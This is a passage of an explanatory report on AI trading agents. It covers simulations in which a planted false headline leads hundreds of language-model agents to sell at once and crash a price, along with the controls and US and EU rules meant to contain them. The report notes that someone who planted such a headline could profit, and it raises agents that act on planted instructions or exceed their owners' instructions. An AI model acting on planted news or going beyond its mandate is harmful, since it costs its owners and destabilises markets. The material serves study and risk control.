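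When a private customer loses money, who pays could depend on how well the agent's actions were recorded. Robinhood says its support team can see what a customer asked an agent to do and what the agent did. That information could show whether the agent exceeded its instructions, but not necessarily why it made a particular trade. The lawyer Christiana Aristidou told Adoni that a court case may first turn to whether anyone can reconstruct what happened, and only then to who is liable.

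One experimental design makes part of this easier by allowing the agent only to propose trades. Ordinary software then checks each request against the owner's rules and any approvals it needs. Ren and colleagues report that in a small test this design blocked all 36 unauthorised requests and allowed all 8 valid ones, while an agent with the same rules written into its instructions let 20 of the 36 through. The software also records which rules and approvals allowed each trade, so a reviewer would not have to rely on the agent for that information, but would still have to work out why the agent proposed the trade.

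## A simulated market of language-model agents: from one headline to a crash

Tests on a single agent can show whether a false headline changes its decision, but not what happens when hundreds of agents read the same headline and sell into the same market. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) simulated such a market. They measured how three language models trade one position, then filled the market with up to 800 agents that trade the same way. With 400 agents, one false headline crashed the price in every run.

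They had already rated 15 published designs for trading agents. None described a way to stop trading without waiting for the language model to answer. Code was available for seven of the designs, and none of it enforced a loss limit or a position limit outside the model. These seven are research prototypes that cannot send real orders, so the missing limits do no harm unless someone connects one to a brokerage account without adding them.

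### How three models traded on one headline

The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek's V4 Flash and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Each model saw 108 market snapshots three times. Each snapshot showed recent prices for Microsoft, JPMorgan or Exxon Mobil, and a holding of 300 shares that was either just bought or down 3 percent. Half the snapshots also included an unsourced report that the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. The model then chose whether to buy, sell or hold, and how many shares to trade.

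Luna sold in 77 percent of the cases with the headline, and DeepSeek and Gemini sold in all of them. When they sold, they sold all or nearly all of the 300 shares, although they could have chosen any smaller number. Luna and DeepSeek also usually sold when the headline was about a profit warning or a chief executive's resignation instead of the SEC story.

Without a headline, the models differed. Luna never traded. DeepSeek sold in 89 percent of cases when the price had just fallen 6 percent and its holding was losing money. Gemini often bought after a fall if it had just acquired its shares, but sometimes sold if it was already losing money.

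The researchers also showed the models four hoaxes that had moved real share prices. The table gives the proportion of decisions in which each model sold.

| Hoax | Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013, with one name changed | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Report of an explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
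| Fake tweet from the drug company Eli Lilly, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

Gemini sold in only 28 percent of decisions when the tweet said that "Barack Obama" was injured, as the original did, but in 96 percent when it said "the President" instead. With the original wording, 98 of the 116 replies in which Gemini did not sell mentioned the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax. Gemini had apparently recalled the event rather than assessed the claim. A firm that tests its agent on famous hoaxes could therefore mistake recall of those hoaxes for an ability to judge new claims.

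Luna usually held its shares after the two explosion stories and said that the news needed confirmation. But it sold most of the time after the SEC headline, even though that headline had no source.

### The simulated market

The simulation follows one stock for an hour. Each share is worth $100 throughout, so any lower price is a mistake. Value traders correct it by buying 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100.

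Each agent holds 300 shares and makes one decision every 240 seconds, which is how long TradingAgents, a published design in which several agents confer, took to decide. The agents start at different times, so their orders arrive over about four minutes. Each agent buys or sells at random, with the probabilities from the first test, instead of asking a language model each time.

The price stops falling when value traders buy as fast as everyone else sells. If everyone else sells *s* shares a second, it stops *s*/80 dollars below $100. The table compares this formula's results with the simulation's for two programs that sell at a steady rate and for 400 agents that all sell after the headline.

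| Seller | Shares | Seconds | Shares per second | Fall according to the sum | Fall in the simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small selling program | 120,000 | 600 | 200 | $2.50 | 2.6% |
| Large selling program | 220,000 | 300 | 733 | $9.17 | 9.2% |
| 400 agents | 120,000 | 240 | 500 | $6.25 | about 9.6% |

The sum is accurate for the two programs but much too low for the agents. It would be even lower if it accounted for the one agent in 15 that never receives the headline.

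The calculation assumes steady selling, but each agent sells its whole holding in one order, and the orders bunch by chance. On average, ten of the 400 agents sell in any six seconds. If 15 do, they sell 750 shares a second, and the calculation gives a fall of $9.38.

In a calm market, such a short burst would have little effect, because the price moves only about 3 percent of the remaining distance to its new level each second. But the simulation increases the price impact of each share up to fivefold as price swings grow, to imitate how buyers disappear in a crash. At the maximum, the price moves about 16 percent of the remaining distance each second, and one agent's order lowers it by 60 cents instead of 12.

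The results for 200 agents are consistent with this explanation. For that many agents, the sum gives a fall of only $3.13, less than the 5 percent that Wang and Saxena count as a flash crash. Yet the market crashed in over 90 percent of runs when price impact could rise, and in none when it could not.

### From 100 agents to 300

With 100 DeepSeek agents, the headline caused a flash crash in 2 percent of runs. This rose to 30 percent with 150 agents, 92 percent with 200, and 100 percent with 300 or more. Results were similar for the other two models. A market can therefore seem safe with few agents and become fragile after a fairly small increase in their number.

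In one run with 400 agents, nothing happened for four minutes after the headline, because the agents were still deciding. The price then fell to about $91 and recovered within minutes. In runs like this, the agents sold 63 percent of their owners' shares at least 5 percent below their true value. Someone who had bet on a fall before planting the headline could have profited without breaking into any of the agents.

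The four quiet minutes would have been useful in 2013, when the first denial of the AP tweet came just over two minutes after it was posted. A slow agent could check for corrections just before it sends an order, and its owner would have time to cancel. In the simulation, the agents don't check for corrections, nobody cancels their orders, and no denial reaches them.

### Making someone else's crash worse

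The agents could also turn an ordinary fall into a crash without any false news. The small selling program lowered the price by 2.6 percent on its own. With 300 DeepSeek agents in the market, the same program caused a flash crash in 94 percent of runs. The falling price left the agents with losses on their holdings, some agents sold, and their sales deepened the others' losses.

The large selling program, which imitated the crash of May 2010, lowered the price by 9.2 percent on its own and by 17.3 percent with 400 DeepSeek agents. Gemini agents made the fall only slightly worse, at 10.8 percent, because some of them bought as the price dropped. Luna agents had no effect because they did not react to prices, though a model like Luna can still start a crash by selling on news.

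These results are less certain than the headline results because they depend on how often a model sells in each situation, which the researchers estimated from only nine answers per situation. When they resampled the answers, the fall with 400 DeepSeek agents stayed between about 15.8 and 18.1 percent, but the share of runs in which 800 Gemini agents turned the small program into a crash ranged from 0 to 100 percent.

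When the DeepSeek agents made decisions every 60 seconds instead of every 240, the price fall under the large program deepened to 35.9 percent, because the agents sold again before value traders could absorb the earlier sales.

### A freeze, a loss limit and a second source

Wang and Saxena then added three automatic controls that don't use the language model. A freeze blocks new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent, and also prevents it from buying more than its original 300 shares. A second-source rule lets an agent act on a headline only if another source confirms it. The table shows the average deepest fall with 400 DeepSeek agents.

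| Control | False headline | Small selling program | Large selling program |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Agents without controls | 9.6% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Second-source rule | 0.1% | 6.7% | 17.3% |
| Loss limit | 3.6% | 3.3% | 9.2% |
| Freeze | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Freeze and loss limit | 1.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Limit Up-Limit Down | 8.2% | 6.7% | 12.9% |

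The second-source rule stopped the headline crash completely, but only because the researchers gave the false story no second source. A real rumour may have several sources, as the tariff headline did in 2025. When the rule failed for a random half of the 400 agents, the market crashed in 88 percent of runs. The rule also had no effect when agents were reacting to prices instead of news.

The loss limit worked because it took sellers out of the market. An agent that bought at $100 stops trading at about $97, so few sellers remain to push the price much lower. Six percent of headline runs still crashed because many agents sold before they had lost anything.

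The freeze worked against all three shocks because it acts very early. The simulation's settings imply that it triggers when the price falls roughly 20 cents within a minute, which two agents could cause by selling at the same time. The rest of the orders then never reach the market.

A further test addressed the concern that halts trap investors when bad news is true. In it, the share's true value fell by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents pushed the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their owners ended 4 to 6 percentage points worse off than if they had kept their shares. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price settled within 0.1 percent of the new value.

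### Stop-loss orders and exchange pauses

A loss limit can stop an agent from trading, or it can sell the agent's shares, as a stop-loss order does. This choice strongly affected the results of the simulation. With stop-loss orders at the same 3 percent threshold, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs.

This is the chain reaction of the ten stop-loss orders on a larger scale. One 300-share sale lowers the price by at least 12 cents, so it triggers every stop-loss order set within 12 cents below the current price. If all 120,000 shares were sold at once, they would lower the price by $48 even at the calm-market price impact. The freeze did not help because it covered only the agents' own orders, and the broker executed the stop-loss orders directly.

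A real share would probably fall less. The simulation assumes that each share sold moves the price by at least the same amount, however low the price gets, while in a real market a low price might attract new buyers. But the direction of the result fits the forced sales on crypto exchanges in October 2025.

Limit Up-Limit Down did not pause trading in any of 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. Its price band follows the five-minute average price, which moves as the agents' orders arrive over four minutes. For example, if the price falls steadily from $100 to $92 in four minutes, the five-minute average is $96.80 and the lower edge of the band is $91.96, so the price never reaches it. The large selling program triggered about two pauses per run, which removed roughly half of the extra fall that the agents caused.

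### False halts

The freeze sometimes stopped trading when nothing was wrong. In an hour without any shock, it halted trading an average of 0.6 times with 400 DeepSeek agents and 2.4 times with 400 Gemini agents. At ten minutes each, the Gemini halts would take up 24 minutes of every hour. The Gemini agents set off the freeze more often because they traded more in quiet markets.

Raising the trigger from three to five standard deviations of normal price movement cut the halts to 0.2 an hour for DeepSeek and 1.5 an hour for Gemini. Together with the loss limit, the higher trigger still kept each fall within 1.5 percentage points of the fall without agents.

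Real markets would probably produce more false halts than the simulation, because real share prices move by more than three standard deviations much more often. The simulation's random price movements follow a bell curve, on which such moves are very rare. Whoever sets the trigger therefore has to decide how many unnecessary halts to accept, and a trader who is tired of them may be tempted to loosen it, as Citigroup's staff did with their price threshold in 2020.

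### When the crash faded

Wang and Saxena changed one setting at a time to see whether the headline crash depended on it. The table shows some of the changes that mattered most, all with DeepSeek agents.

| Change | Runs that crashed with 200 agents | Runs that crashed with 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93% | 100% |
| Each agent has its own decision time, from 60 to 600 seconds | 0% | 13% |
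| Value traders buy twice as much | 0% | 100% |
| The headline reaches only half of the agents | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Agents have five different investor personalities | 4% | 100% |

Most changes only raised the number of agents needed to cause a crash. Varying the agents' decision times had the largest effect and is arguably the most realistic change, because real agents run on different schedules. Even with varied times, 600 agents crashed the market in 97 percent of runs.

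A market with a mixture of all three models still crashed in 92 percent of runs with 200 agents, because all three sell on the headline. Giving agents different personalities did more to prevent crashes from the headline, because agents playing long-term savers and value investors kept their shares. But Luna, which had ignored falling prices, began to react to them when the researchers told some agents to act as momentum traders, who follow recent price moves. With 400 Luna agents with mixed personalities, the small selling program caused a crash in every run.

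### How closely the simulation resembles a real market

Some of the simulation's assumptions make a crash less likely than in reality. Its value traders know exactly what the share is worth and buy more as it gets cheaper. In May 2010 and August 2015, many of the firms that normally buy did not know whether prices were real and stopped buying.

Other assumptions make a crash more likely. Each agent has $30,000 in the same share, nobody else recognises the hoax and buys, and every sale goes straight to the market. Wang and Saxena say their market resembles that of a thinly traded share. In a market five times deeper, the crash required 1,500 agents. That is about 1 percent of the 150,000 agent accounts Robinhood reported by September 2026, but all 1,500 would have to own the same share and react in much the same way within a few minutes.

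The researchers chose the size of the large selling program to make the simulation resemble the 2010 crash, so the resemblance is not evidence for the model. *Persona-Trained Monte Carlo* (2026) argues that, for market models in general, very different models can reproduce the same price patterns, so a match is only weak evidence that any one of them works as real markets do.

There is better support for using the measured probabilities to simulate the agents' decisions. In 15 further runs, Luna itself made the decisions after the headline, using prices that the agents' sales had already moved. The market crashed in 9 of 10 runs with 200 agents and in all 5 with 400, the same as when the agents followed the measured probabilities.

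The simulation is therefore fairly good evidence that agents which sell everything on the same news can overwhelm buyers, and that stopping an agent is safer than making it sell. It is poor evidence about how many agents a particular share could withstand. To estimate that number, the researchers suggest fitting a more detailed simulator to the order book of a single share.

### Agents that ignored the crowd

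Experiments at the US Federal Reserve seem to point the other way. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, Hansen and Lee (2025) tested whether language models herd, which they define as ignoring one's own information to follow other traders. They repeated an experiment that other researchers had run with 32 finance professionals in London, replacing the people with four language models from 2024 and 2025.

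The traders deal in an asset worth either 0 or 100. Each sees the current price, what earlier traders did, and a private signal that is right 70 percent of the time. In one version of the game, where following one's own signal is always best, the models fully did so in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. In a second version, where copying others is sometimes profitable, the figures were 97 and 51 percent. The models never herded in either version, but the professionals clearly herded in only about 5 or 6 percent of decisions, so there was little room for improvement.

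This was partly a mistake. In an example from a later presentation of the study (Hansen and Lee, 2026), the price was 62 after four purchases and one sale. A model with a bad signal valued the asset at 30 and sold. If it had considered what the earlier purchases revealed about other traders' signals, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought. When the researchers told the models when copying would be profitable, the models herded in 47 percent of decisions.

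The two studies can be reconciled. The agents in the simulated headline crash did not copy one another either, but sold together because they had all read the same headline. In the Federal Reserve experiment, each trader had a separate signal. If each signal is right 70 percent of the time and 400 agents each follow their own, about 280 will be right and 120 wrong, and many of their orders will cancel out. If all 400 follow one shared signal, they will all be wrong 30 percent of the time, even if none of them copies the others. Hansen and Lee say that their definition leaves out this kind of correlation, and that they did not try to model a realistic market.

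The results conflict more on how agents respond to prices. DeepSeek agents sold because the price was falling, while the Federal Reserve's agents mostly ignored the market trend. The models differed, and so did the situations, since the DeepSeek agents sold mainly when they were losing money on shares they already owned.

In the Federal Reserve study, a small input change also had a large effect. Originally, a white signal meant good news and a blue one meant bad news. When the researchers made red the good signal and green the bad one, the models traded the wrong way in a quarter of decisions on average. This was due to Claude 3.5, which got every decision wrong, while the newer Claude 3.7 was hardly affected.

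### Other simulated markets and Project Logos

Language-model agents can also steady a market. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) replaced simulated traders who bought and sold at random with language-model agents. When the agents had accurate information, the price stayed closer to its true value as their share of the market grew. But when they all read the same misleading commentary, they mispriced the asset together, and more capable models acted more alike, according to Wang and Saxena. Whether agreement among agents helps or harms therefore depends on the quality of what they read.

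Agents behaved differently across experiments without planted news. *LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders* (2025) reports that they usually kept prices near the true value in a type of market where people tend to produce bubbles, and that their final results varied less than people's. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) found that agents showed human habits, including expecting recent price trends to continue. *Machine Spirits* (2026) compared a wide range of models in a market of six traders and found large differences between the models. It suggests that earlier experiments may have looked reassuring because they used too few kinds of agent.

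In Project Logos, the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank are building their own simulated market, in which language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) says the aim is to find out what makes the agents' decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS poster, the partners also plan to study how agents amplify market stress and to test ways of changing the agents' behaviour. The project was still under way in June 2026, with no published results.

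In a speech that month, *Agents of change* (2026), Sarah Breeden of the Bank of England said the simulations could help show whether markets need something like a market-wide kill switch for faulty AI models. Project Logos studies how managers divide money between investments, so it may reveal more about agents gradually crowding into the same assets than about a four-minute crash.

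## What the rules require of firms and their staff

Firms trading in real markets must already use controls similar to some that Wang and Saxena simulated. In the US, brokers must put automatic limits on the orders they send. In the EU, firms must also test their trading programs, watch them live and be able to cancel all their orders at once. Neither set of rules requires a person to approve ordinary orders, and both are older than language-model trading agents.

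### The US rule: limits that the broker controls

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), the rule covers brokers that trade directly on an exchange, including those that let customers use their connection. It does not distinguish between orders from people and orders from programs.

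The Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires two kinds of automatic financial check. One rejects orders that would take a customer, or the broker as a whole, over a credit or capital limit. For example, if a customer with a $1 million limit has already bought $900,000 of shares, the software must reject a further order for $200,000.

The other check rejects orders that look like mistakes, either because they are duplicates or because the price or size seems wrong "on an order-by-order basis or over a short period of time". Limits over a period matter in a case like Knight's, where each trade was small.

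The broker must keep both the financial and the legal checks under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them. If a customer is itself a registered broker, the broker can let it run some of the legal checks, such as those for banned securities, but not the financial limits.

The SEC's market access rule requires brokers to ensure that surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades. A broker must also review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. The *Market Access Rule* page of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, describes periodic testing of the controls as the basis for this certification. FINRA also requires staff who design or significantly modify trading algorithms to register. The SEC's rule itself does not mention kill switches or the testing of new programs, and it sets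 no deadline for anyone to react to a problem.

The rule also leaves the size of each limit to the broker, which must choose an "appropriate" one. A single legal figure would work badly because a $50 million order is routine for a large bank but far too large for a small broker. But a firm that sets its own limit may think it adequate and find out only in an accident that it was much too loose.

### The EU rules: testing, monitoring and a kill switch

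MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment firms and markets, requires firms that trade by algorithm to have resilient systems, suitable trading limits and ways to prevent incorrect orders, according to A&O Shearman's *ESMA announces intention to publish guidance on algorithmic pre-trade controls*. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), a technical standard known as RTS 6, sets out the details. The table compares the main duties in RTS 6 with those in the US rule.

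| Duty | US market access rule | EU's RTS 6 | Kind of supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a program and approve its use | Not mentioned | Required, with sign-off by someone senior management has chosen | Preset limits |
| Block orders with an extreme price or size | Required | Required, along with a cap on the number of messages | Preset limits |
| Block orders that exceed the firm's risk limits | Required | Required | Preset limits |
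| Stop a program that repeats itself | A check for duplicate orders | Automatic shutdown after a set number of repeats, until a designated person restarts it | Preset limits |
| Release an order that a limit has blocked | Not mentioned | Only in exceptional cases, after a check by risk staff and approval by a designated person | Prior approval |
| Watch trading as it happens | Immediate trade reports to surveillance staff | Required of both the trader and independent risk staff | Live monitoring |
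| Cancel all open orders | Not mentioned | Required | Live monitoring |
| Review the controls every year | Required, with the chief executive's certificate | Required, with senior management's approval | Preset limits |

Signing off a new program counts here as setting limits in advance, because a person approves the program once, not each order. The rules provide for prior approval of individual orders only when the software has already stopped them.

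Before using an algorithm that sends orders, a firm must test it away from live systems to check that it does not "behave in an unintended manner", does not add to disorder in the market and keeps working under stress. The firm must also cap the number of securities and exchanges the algorithm can use, the size of its positions, and the price, value and number of its orders. It must record every material change to the software, including when it was made, who made it and who approved it. Such a record might have prompted a second check at Knight, but it would not by itself have revealed the server that still had the old code.

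Firms must also test once a year whether their systems can handle twice the highest number of messages and twice the highest trading volume of the previous six months. This test mainly measures capacity. A program could process the extra volume without error and still sell faster because of it, as the selling program did in May 2010. The separate duty not to add to disorder covers that behaviour, but to test for it, a firm would have to simulate how the program's own sales affect volume, which it cannot do by replaying old data.

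Few of these duties concern the program's inputs. A firm must check that its software correctly handles data from the exchange, and must run simulated attacks every year to test whether its systems can resist hacking. It must also compare its own trading logs with the records of exchanges and brokers, in real time if they provide the data in real time. That comparison could have stopped the agent in the *TradeTrap* experiment that kept selling shares it no longer had. But RTS 6 doesn't require firms to check whether a headline is true, so a program can meet all these requirements and still trade on a hoax.

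### Five seconds for the alert, no deadline for the person

RTS 6 requires monitoring systems to issue alerts "within five seconds after the relevant event". On average, Knight made about 7,400 trades and added $12 million of unwanted positions every five seconds. That $12 million was less than 0.2 percent of the final $6.65 billion, so a timely alert would have been early enough to prevent most of the position if someone had acted on it immediately.

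Staff have no equivalent deadline. They must respond "in a timely manner", and the firm must act as soon as possible. If Knight's staff had taken five minutes to respond, the firm's positions would have reached about $740 million at the same average rate. A fixed deadline would be hard to write into law, because some alerts require a few minutes of investigation and others require someone to stop trading at once. Citigroup's 284 alerts in 2022 appeared within seconds, and the covering team did not pass them on.

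The kill switch, which the regulation calls "kill functionality", must let a firm "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". Read narrowly, this covers only orders the firm has already sent, and a faulty router like Knight's would have kept sending new ones. Stopping the program itself falls under a separate duty to have arrangements for shutting down an algorithm where appropriate, so a firm needs to test both cancellation and shutdown.

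RTS 6 requires each firm to write its own policy on using the kill switch, but does not specify who may press it. Compliance staff must either have direct access to the switch or be in contact at all times with someone who does. They must also be able to contact the person responsible for each algorithm. Risk and compliance staff need enough authority to challenge the traders. Regulators and exchanges must always be able to reach the people who monitor trading, and the firm must test those contact details, including outside trading hours. Contact alone is not enough. When the New York Stock Exchange reached Knight in 2012, the trading continued.

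A firm must also be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. This is difficult to guarantee, because the effect depends on how many other firms stop trading at the same time, as many did during the flash crash of May 2010.

### ESMA's guidance after the Citigroup crash

On 26 February 2026, ESMA published a supervisory briefing that draws on the review that followed the May 2022 crash. ESMA describes the briefing as non-binding, but the law firm CMS advises firms to treat it as a clear statement of what supervisors expect.

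Under the briefing, a firm must have hard blocks, and ESMA does not count a limit as a hard block if a trader or trading desk can override it. Traders must also not be able to get around one by splitting an order. If the limit is $10 million, a trader whose $15 million order fails should not be able to send two orders for $7.5 million. Risk and compliance staff should be involved in changing the limit. Soft blocks are optional but strongly recommended, and should trigger at lower levels than hard blocks. If an order sets off several soft blocks, staff who monitor trading should get an alert too. At Citigroup, such an alert could have brought in a second person before the trader dismissed the warnings, provided that person responded in time.

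Firms must also apply size limits to both a large order and the pieces an execution algorithm splits it into. If a trader means to sell $10 million of shares but enters $100 million, the algorithm might send 100 orders for $1 million each, all of which would pass a $2 million limit. A limit on the original order could catch the mistake. ESMA also expects a running total, so that the software blocks a 101st order if the algorithm gets stuck in a loop. Knight's router lacked a similar check, comparing the orders it received with the orders it sent. It is less clear whether the guidance would cover a basket of orders for hundreds of different shares, like Citigroup's.

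ESMA suggests that firms consider retesting after they retrain a model, switch to a new data feed or change the trigger for an alert. It also warns that small adjustments, each too minor to require a test, can add up to a different program.

A firm that buys or rents an algorithm remains fully responsible for it and must be able to suspend it without the supplier's consent. Where one firm's algorithm generates an order and another firm executes it, ESMA holds the executing firm responsible for following RTS 6. CMS finds it unclear how this would work in practice. The executing firm may know nothing about the model or the news behind the order, so it could test its own software and limits but not the decision to trade.

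### What changes when the algorithm is an AI model

Neither MiFID II nor RTS 6 mentions AI, but both apply to it. ESMA expects firms to cover AI in their yearly self-assessments and to be able to explain how it affects their algorithms' decisions. When setting pre-trade limits, firms should consider the full range of signals a model might send to the trading program, including signals from models that can give different answers to the same input. This part of the guidance comes closest to addressing the problem of small input changes, since it means planning for the worst signal a model could produce as well as the usual ones.

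A language model that only suggests a trade falls outside these rules if a person then decides on the order and places it without an algorithm. If the model chooses the price, quantity or timing, the testing and monitoring duties still apply even if a trader approves each order.

Ren and colleagues argue that the existing rules rest on three assumptions that language-model agents break:

- Someone has written down the logic of a decision, so a reviewer can inspect it.
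- The firm's books show the state of the system, and staff reconcile them every day.
- A program that has passed its tests will keep doing the same thing until the firm changes it.

Unannounced model updates may cause the most trouble for RTS 6. A firm must retest after a substantial update, but the company that hosts a trading agent's model can update it without the firm's knowledge. The firm could ask for a fixed version in its contract or run a standard set of test cases every morning, though neither would make the agent's answers fully repeatable. Limits on orders and positions are less affected because they work the same way whatever produced the order.

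The EU's AI Act adds little to these requirements because it does not list algorithmic trading as high-risk. Article 14 of the Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. According to CMS, the financial uses on the list are credit scoring and the pricing and assessment of risk for life and health insurance. A trading model therefore need not meet Article 14, even if it can sell a billion dollars of shares. RTS 6 already requires trading firms to have monitoring and a kill switch, but Article 14 would also place some duties on the company that built the model. The EU reviews the high-risk list every year, so algorithmic trading could be added. Trading systems that deal directly with people may already have to meet the Act's transparency rules.

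US bank regulators' newest guidance on models does not cover language-model agents, because a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". The Federal Reserve and two other agencies issued the guidance on 17 April 2026 to replace guidance from 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), also called SR 26-2, is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It recommends that experts with enough independence and standing to force changes examine each important model, and that banks consider the risk of several models failing together because they rely on the same data.

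Oddly, the exclusion means that the guidance covers a neural network that forecasts prices from an order book but not a language-model agent that reads the news and places the order. The guidance also excludes simple rule-based software, which would include a program like Power Peg. Banks must still decide for themselves how to control whatever the guidance leaves out. The guidance is not enforceable, though regulators can still act against unsafe practices.

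The agencies promised to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI "in the near future", according to the law firm Davis Polk. The CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) describes the request as still being planned in July.

### When the customer's agent decides

All these rules give duties to firms, so they fit less well when a customer connects another company's agent to a brokerage account. Robinhood has allowed this since 27 May, according to InvestmentNews' *Robinhood just made a bold move into AI-powered trading* (2026).

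Suppose such an agent reads a false headline and spends $16,000 of a customer's $20,000 on one company's shares. The market access rule still applies, because the order goes through the broker's connection. But the customer has the money, the order is small and the price is normal, so there is no reason for the broker's software to reject it. The rule limits risk to the broker and the market, and does not require the broker to check whether a trade is good for the customer.

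The rule might not prevent a crash caused by many such agents either. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, each of the 400 agents sold at most about $30,000 of shares, so each order would probably pass the broker's checks. The total of $12 million might not exceed a large broker's overall limit, particularly as customers do not need credit to sell shares they own. The rule allows limits on a single security "where appropriate". A broker could use one to slow a wave of sales, but it would also stop customers who had good reasons to sell.

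It is harder to say who should have checked the agent. Brokers say in their terms that it is a third-party tool they do not supervise or audit, and the developer may not be a regulated financial firm. FINRA's registration rule applies to people associated with its member firms, so it presumably does not cover the engineers who build a general-purpose assistant. That leaves the customer, who usually has no way to test a model and may not be watching when it trades.

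Brokers have a reasonable argument for this division. They did not choose the agent, cannot see what it read, and have long carried out customers' bad decisions without having to pay for them. But a broker that builds and advertises a connector for agents knows that software will make the decisions. It is also the only party that sees every order and can block one.

On 23 June 2026, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the SEC to ask whether a customer's use of an outside agent would "alter, limit, or absolve" the broker of its obligations. They also asked when an agent or its developer would have to register, and whether the SEC had required safeguards such as position limits, approval of trades and transaction logs. Other questions were about agents that sell together and agents that act on planted instructions or social media rumours.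 The last of the 13 questions was whether the SEC needs new powers from Congress.

The lawmakers wanted answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?* (elmerdata.ai, 2026), a post on a personal blog, reports that the SEC had not replied publicly by 13 August and that its July statement on its plans announced no rule on agentic trading. The SEC does not have to answer such a letter, and the signatories belong to the minority party. The post also reports that the SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, set out the principle in May that regulated firms are responsible for the results of the tools they deploy. Under this principle, a broker that runs its own agent is responsible for the results, but when a customer connects someone else's agent, it is unclear who has deployed it.

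FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* has the same limit. It reminds brokers that existing rules still apply when they use generative AI, but in this case the customer is using it.

ESMA's briefing more clearly suggests that the broker is responsible. If an algorithm generates an order and only one of the parties is an EU investment firm, ESMA holds that firm responsible for following RTS 6. Applied literally, this would make a European broker responsible for orders from its customers' agents. But ESMA was writing about arrangements between professional market participants, and its guidance is not binding, so a court or national regulator might not extend it to a customer who trades a small account through a chatbot.

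FINRA discussed AI agents again in its annual oversight report for 2027, published on 7 December 2026. According to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*, a quarter of FINRA's member firms now report using generative AI, twice the share a year earlier. For AI agents, FINRA suggests narrow access to systems, detailed logs, clear authority to shut the agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems. These suggestions are for firms, but some of their customers already have agents that can trade.

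## The arguments for and against human supervisors

US and EU rules both rely on people to respond when an automated system goes wrong. Supporters of human supervision argue that people know things that are missing from the data, and that someone must be accountable for each trade. Critics reply that people are too slow to stop a program, lose concentration while watching it, and make their own mistakes under pressure. Some of the best evidence comes from ordinary trading rather than accidents.

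### What changed when the New York trading floor closed

On 23 March 2020, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) closed its trading floor because of COVID-19 and went fully electronic. About 80 percent of its volume was already electronic, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Closing of the New York Stock Exchange’s Trading Floor* (2020). On the floor, brokers had bought and sold for clients, and designated market makers had kept trading orderly in their assigned shares, partly by hand and partly by program.

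Ringgenberg, Brogaard and Roesch (2025), in *Does Floor Trading Matter?*, used the closure to measure what the floor had contributed. Markets were in turmoil that month, so a before-and-after comparison would have mixed the effects of the closure with those of the pandemic. They instead compared NYSE shares with similar shares on Nasdaq, which had no floor. Suppose the average spread (the gap between the best prices to buy and to sell) rose from 10 cents to 16 on NYSE and from 10 cents to 15 on Nasdaq. This method would attribute five cents of the NYSE increase to the pandemic and one cent to the closure.

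Money (2023) reports that spreads on NYSE shares, as a proportion of price, rose by 11 percent relative to the comparison shares. The University at Buffalo's *Not so fast, robots* (2023) reports that pricing errors, which are temporary departures from a share's estimated value, rose by 2 to 6 percent. These effects are modest. On a share with a two-cent spread, an 11 percent increase would add about $11 to the cost of buying 10,000 shares, since a buyer pays roughly half the spread.

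An early draft, quoted in Quantpedia's *Do Floor Traders Matter?*, also found that prices became more volatile. The effects were strongest around the opening and closing auctions, when finding a price is hardest. The researchers suggest that programs can take over routine trading more easily than trading at these unusual moments.

NYSE had already greatly expanded electronic trading at the expense of the floor at the end of 2006. *The Shrinking New York Stock Exchange Floor and the Hybrid Market* reports that trading costs and temporary price swings increased as floor activity fell, although orders went through faster. The similar result from 2020 is therefore unlikely to be due only to the pandemic.

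### Evidence that the floor made closing prices worse

*Vestigial Tails?* (Hu and Murphy, 2020) found that NYSE's closing auctions improved during the same closure. These auctions set the official price at the end of the day. Most traders had to submit their orders by 3:50 p.m., but floor brokers could enter or cancel orders until ten seconds before the 4 p.m. close. The exchange left the brokers' orders out of its public forecasts of the closing price until 3:55.

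With the floor brokers gone, NYSE had matched 84 percent of the auction's final volume by 3:55, up from 56 percent. The gap between the forecast price at 3:55 and the final price shrank by about 31 percent. Nasdaq's auctions did not change significantly, and NYSE's improvements disappeared when the floor reopened on 26 May.

This does not show that human judgement was harmful, because the brokers had a privilege that nobody else had. The auction might have improved just as much if the exchange had kept the brokers and imposed the same deadline on everyone. Hu and Murphy suggest that the privilege may partly subsidise the firms that keep spreads narrow during the rest of the day, which could explain why trading before the auction got worse while the auction got better.

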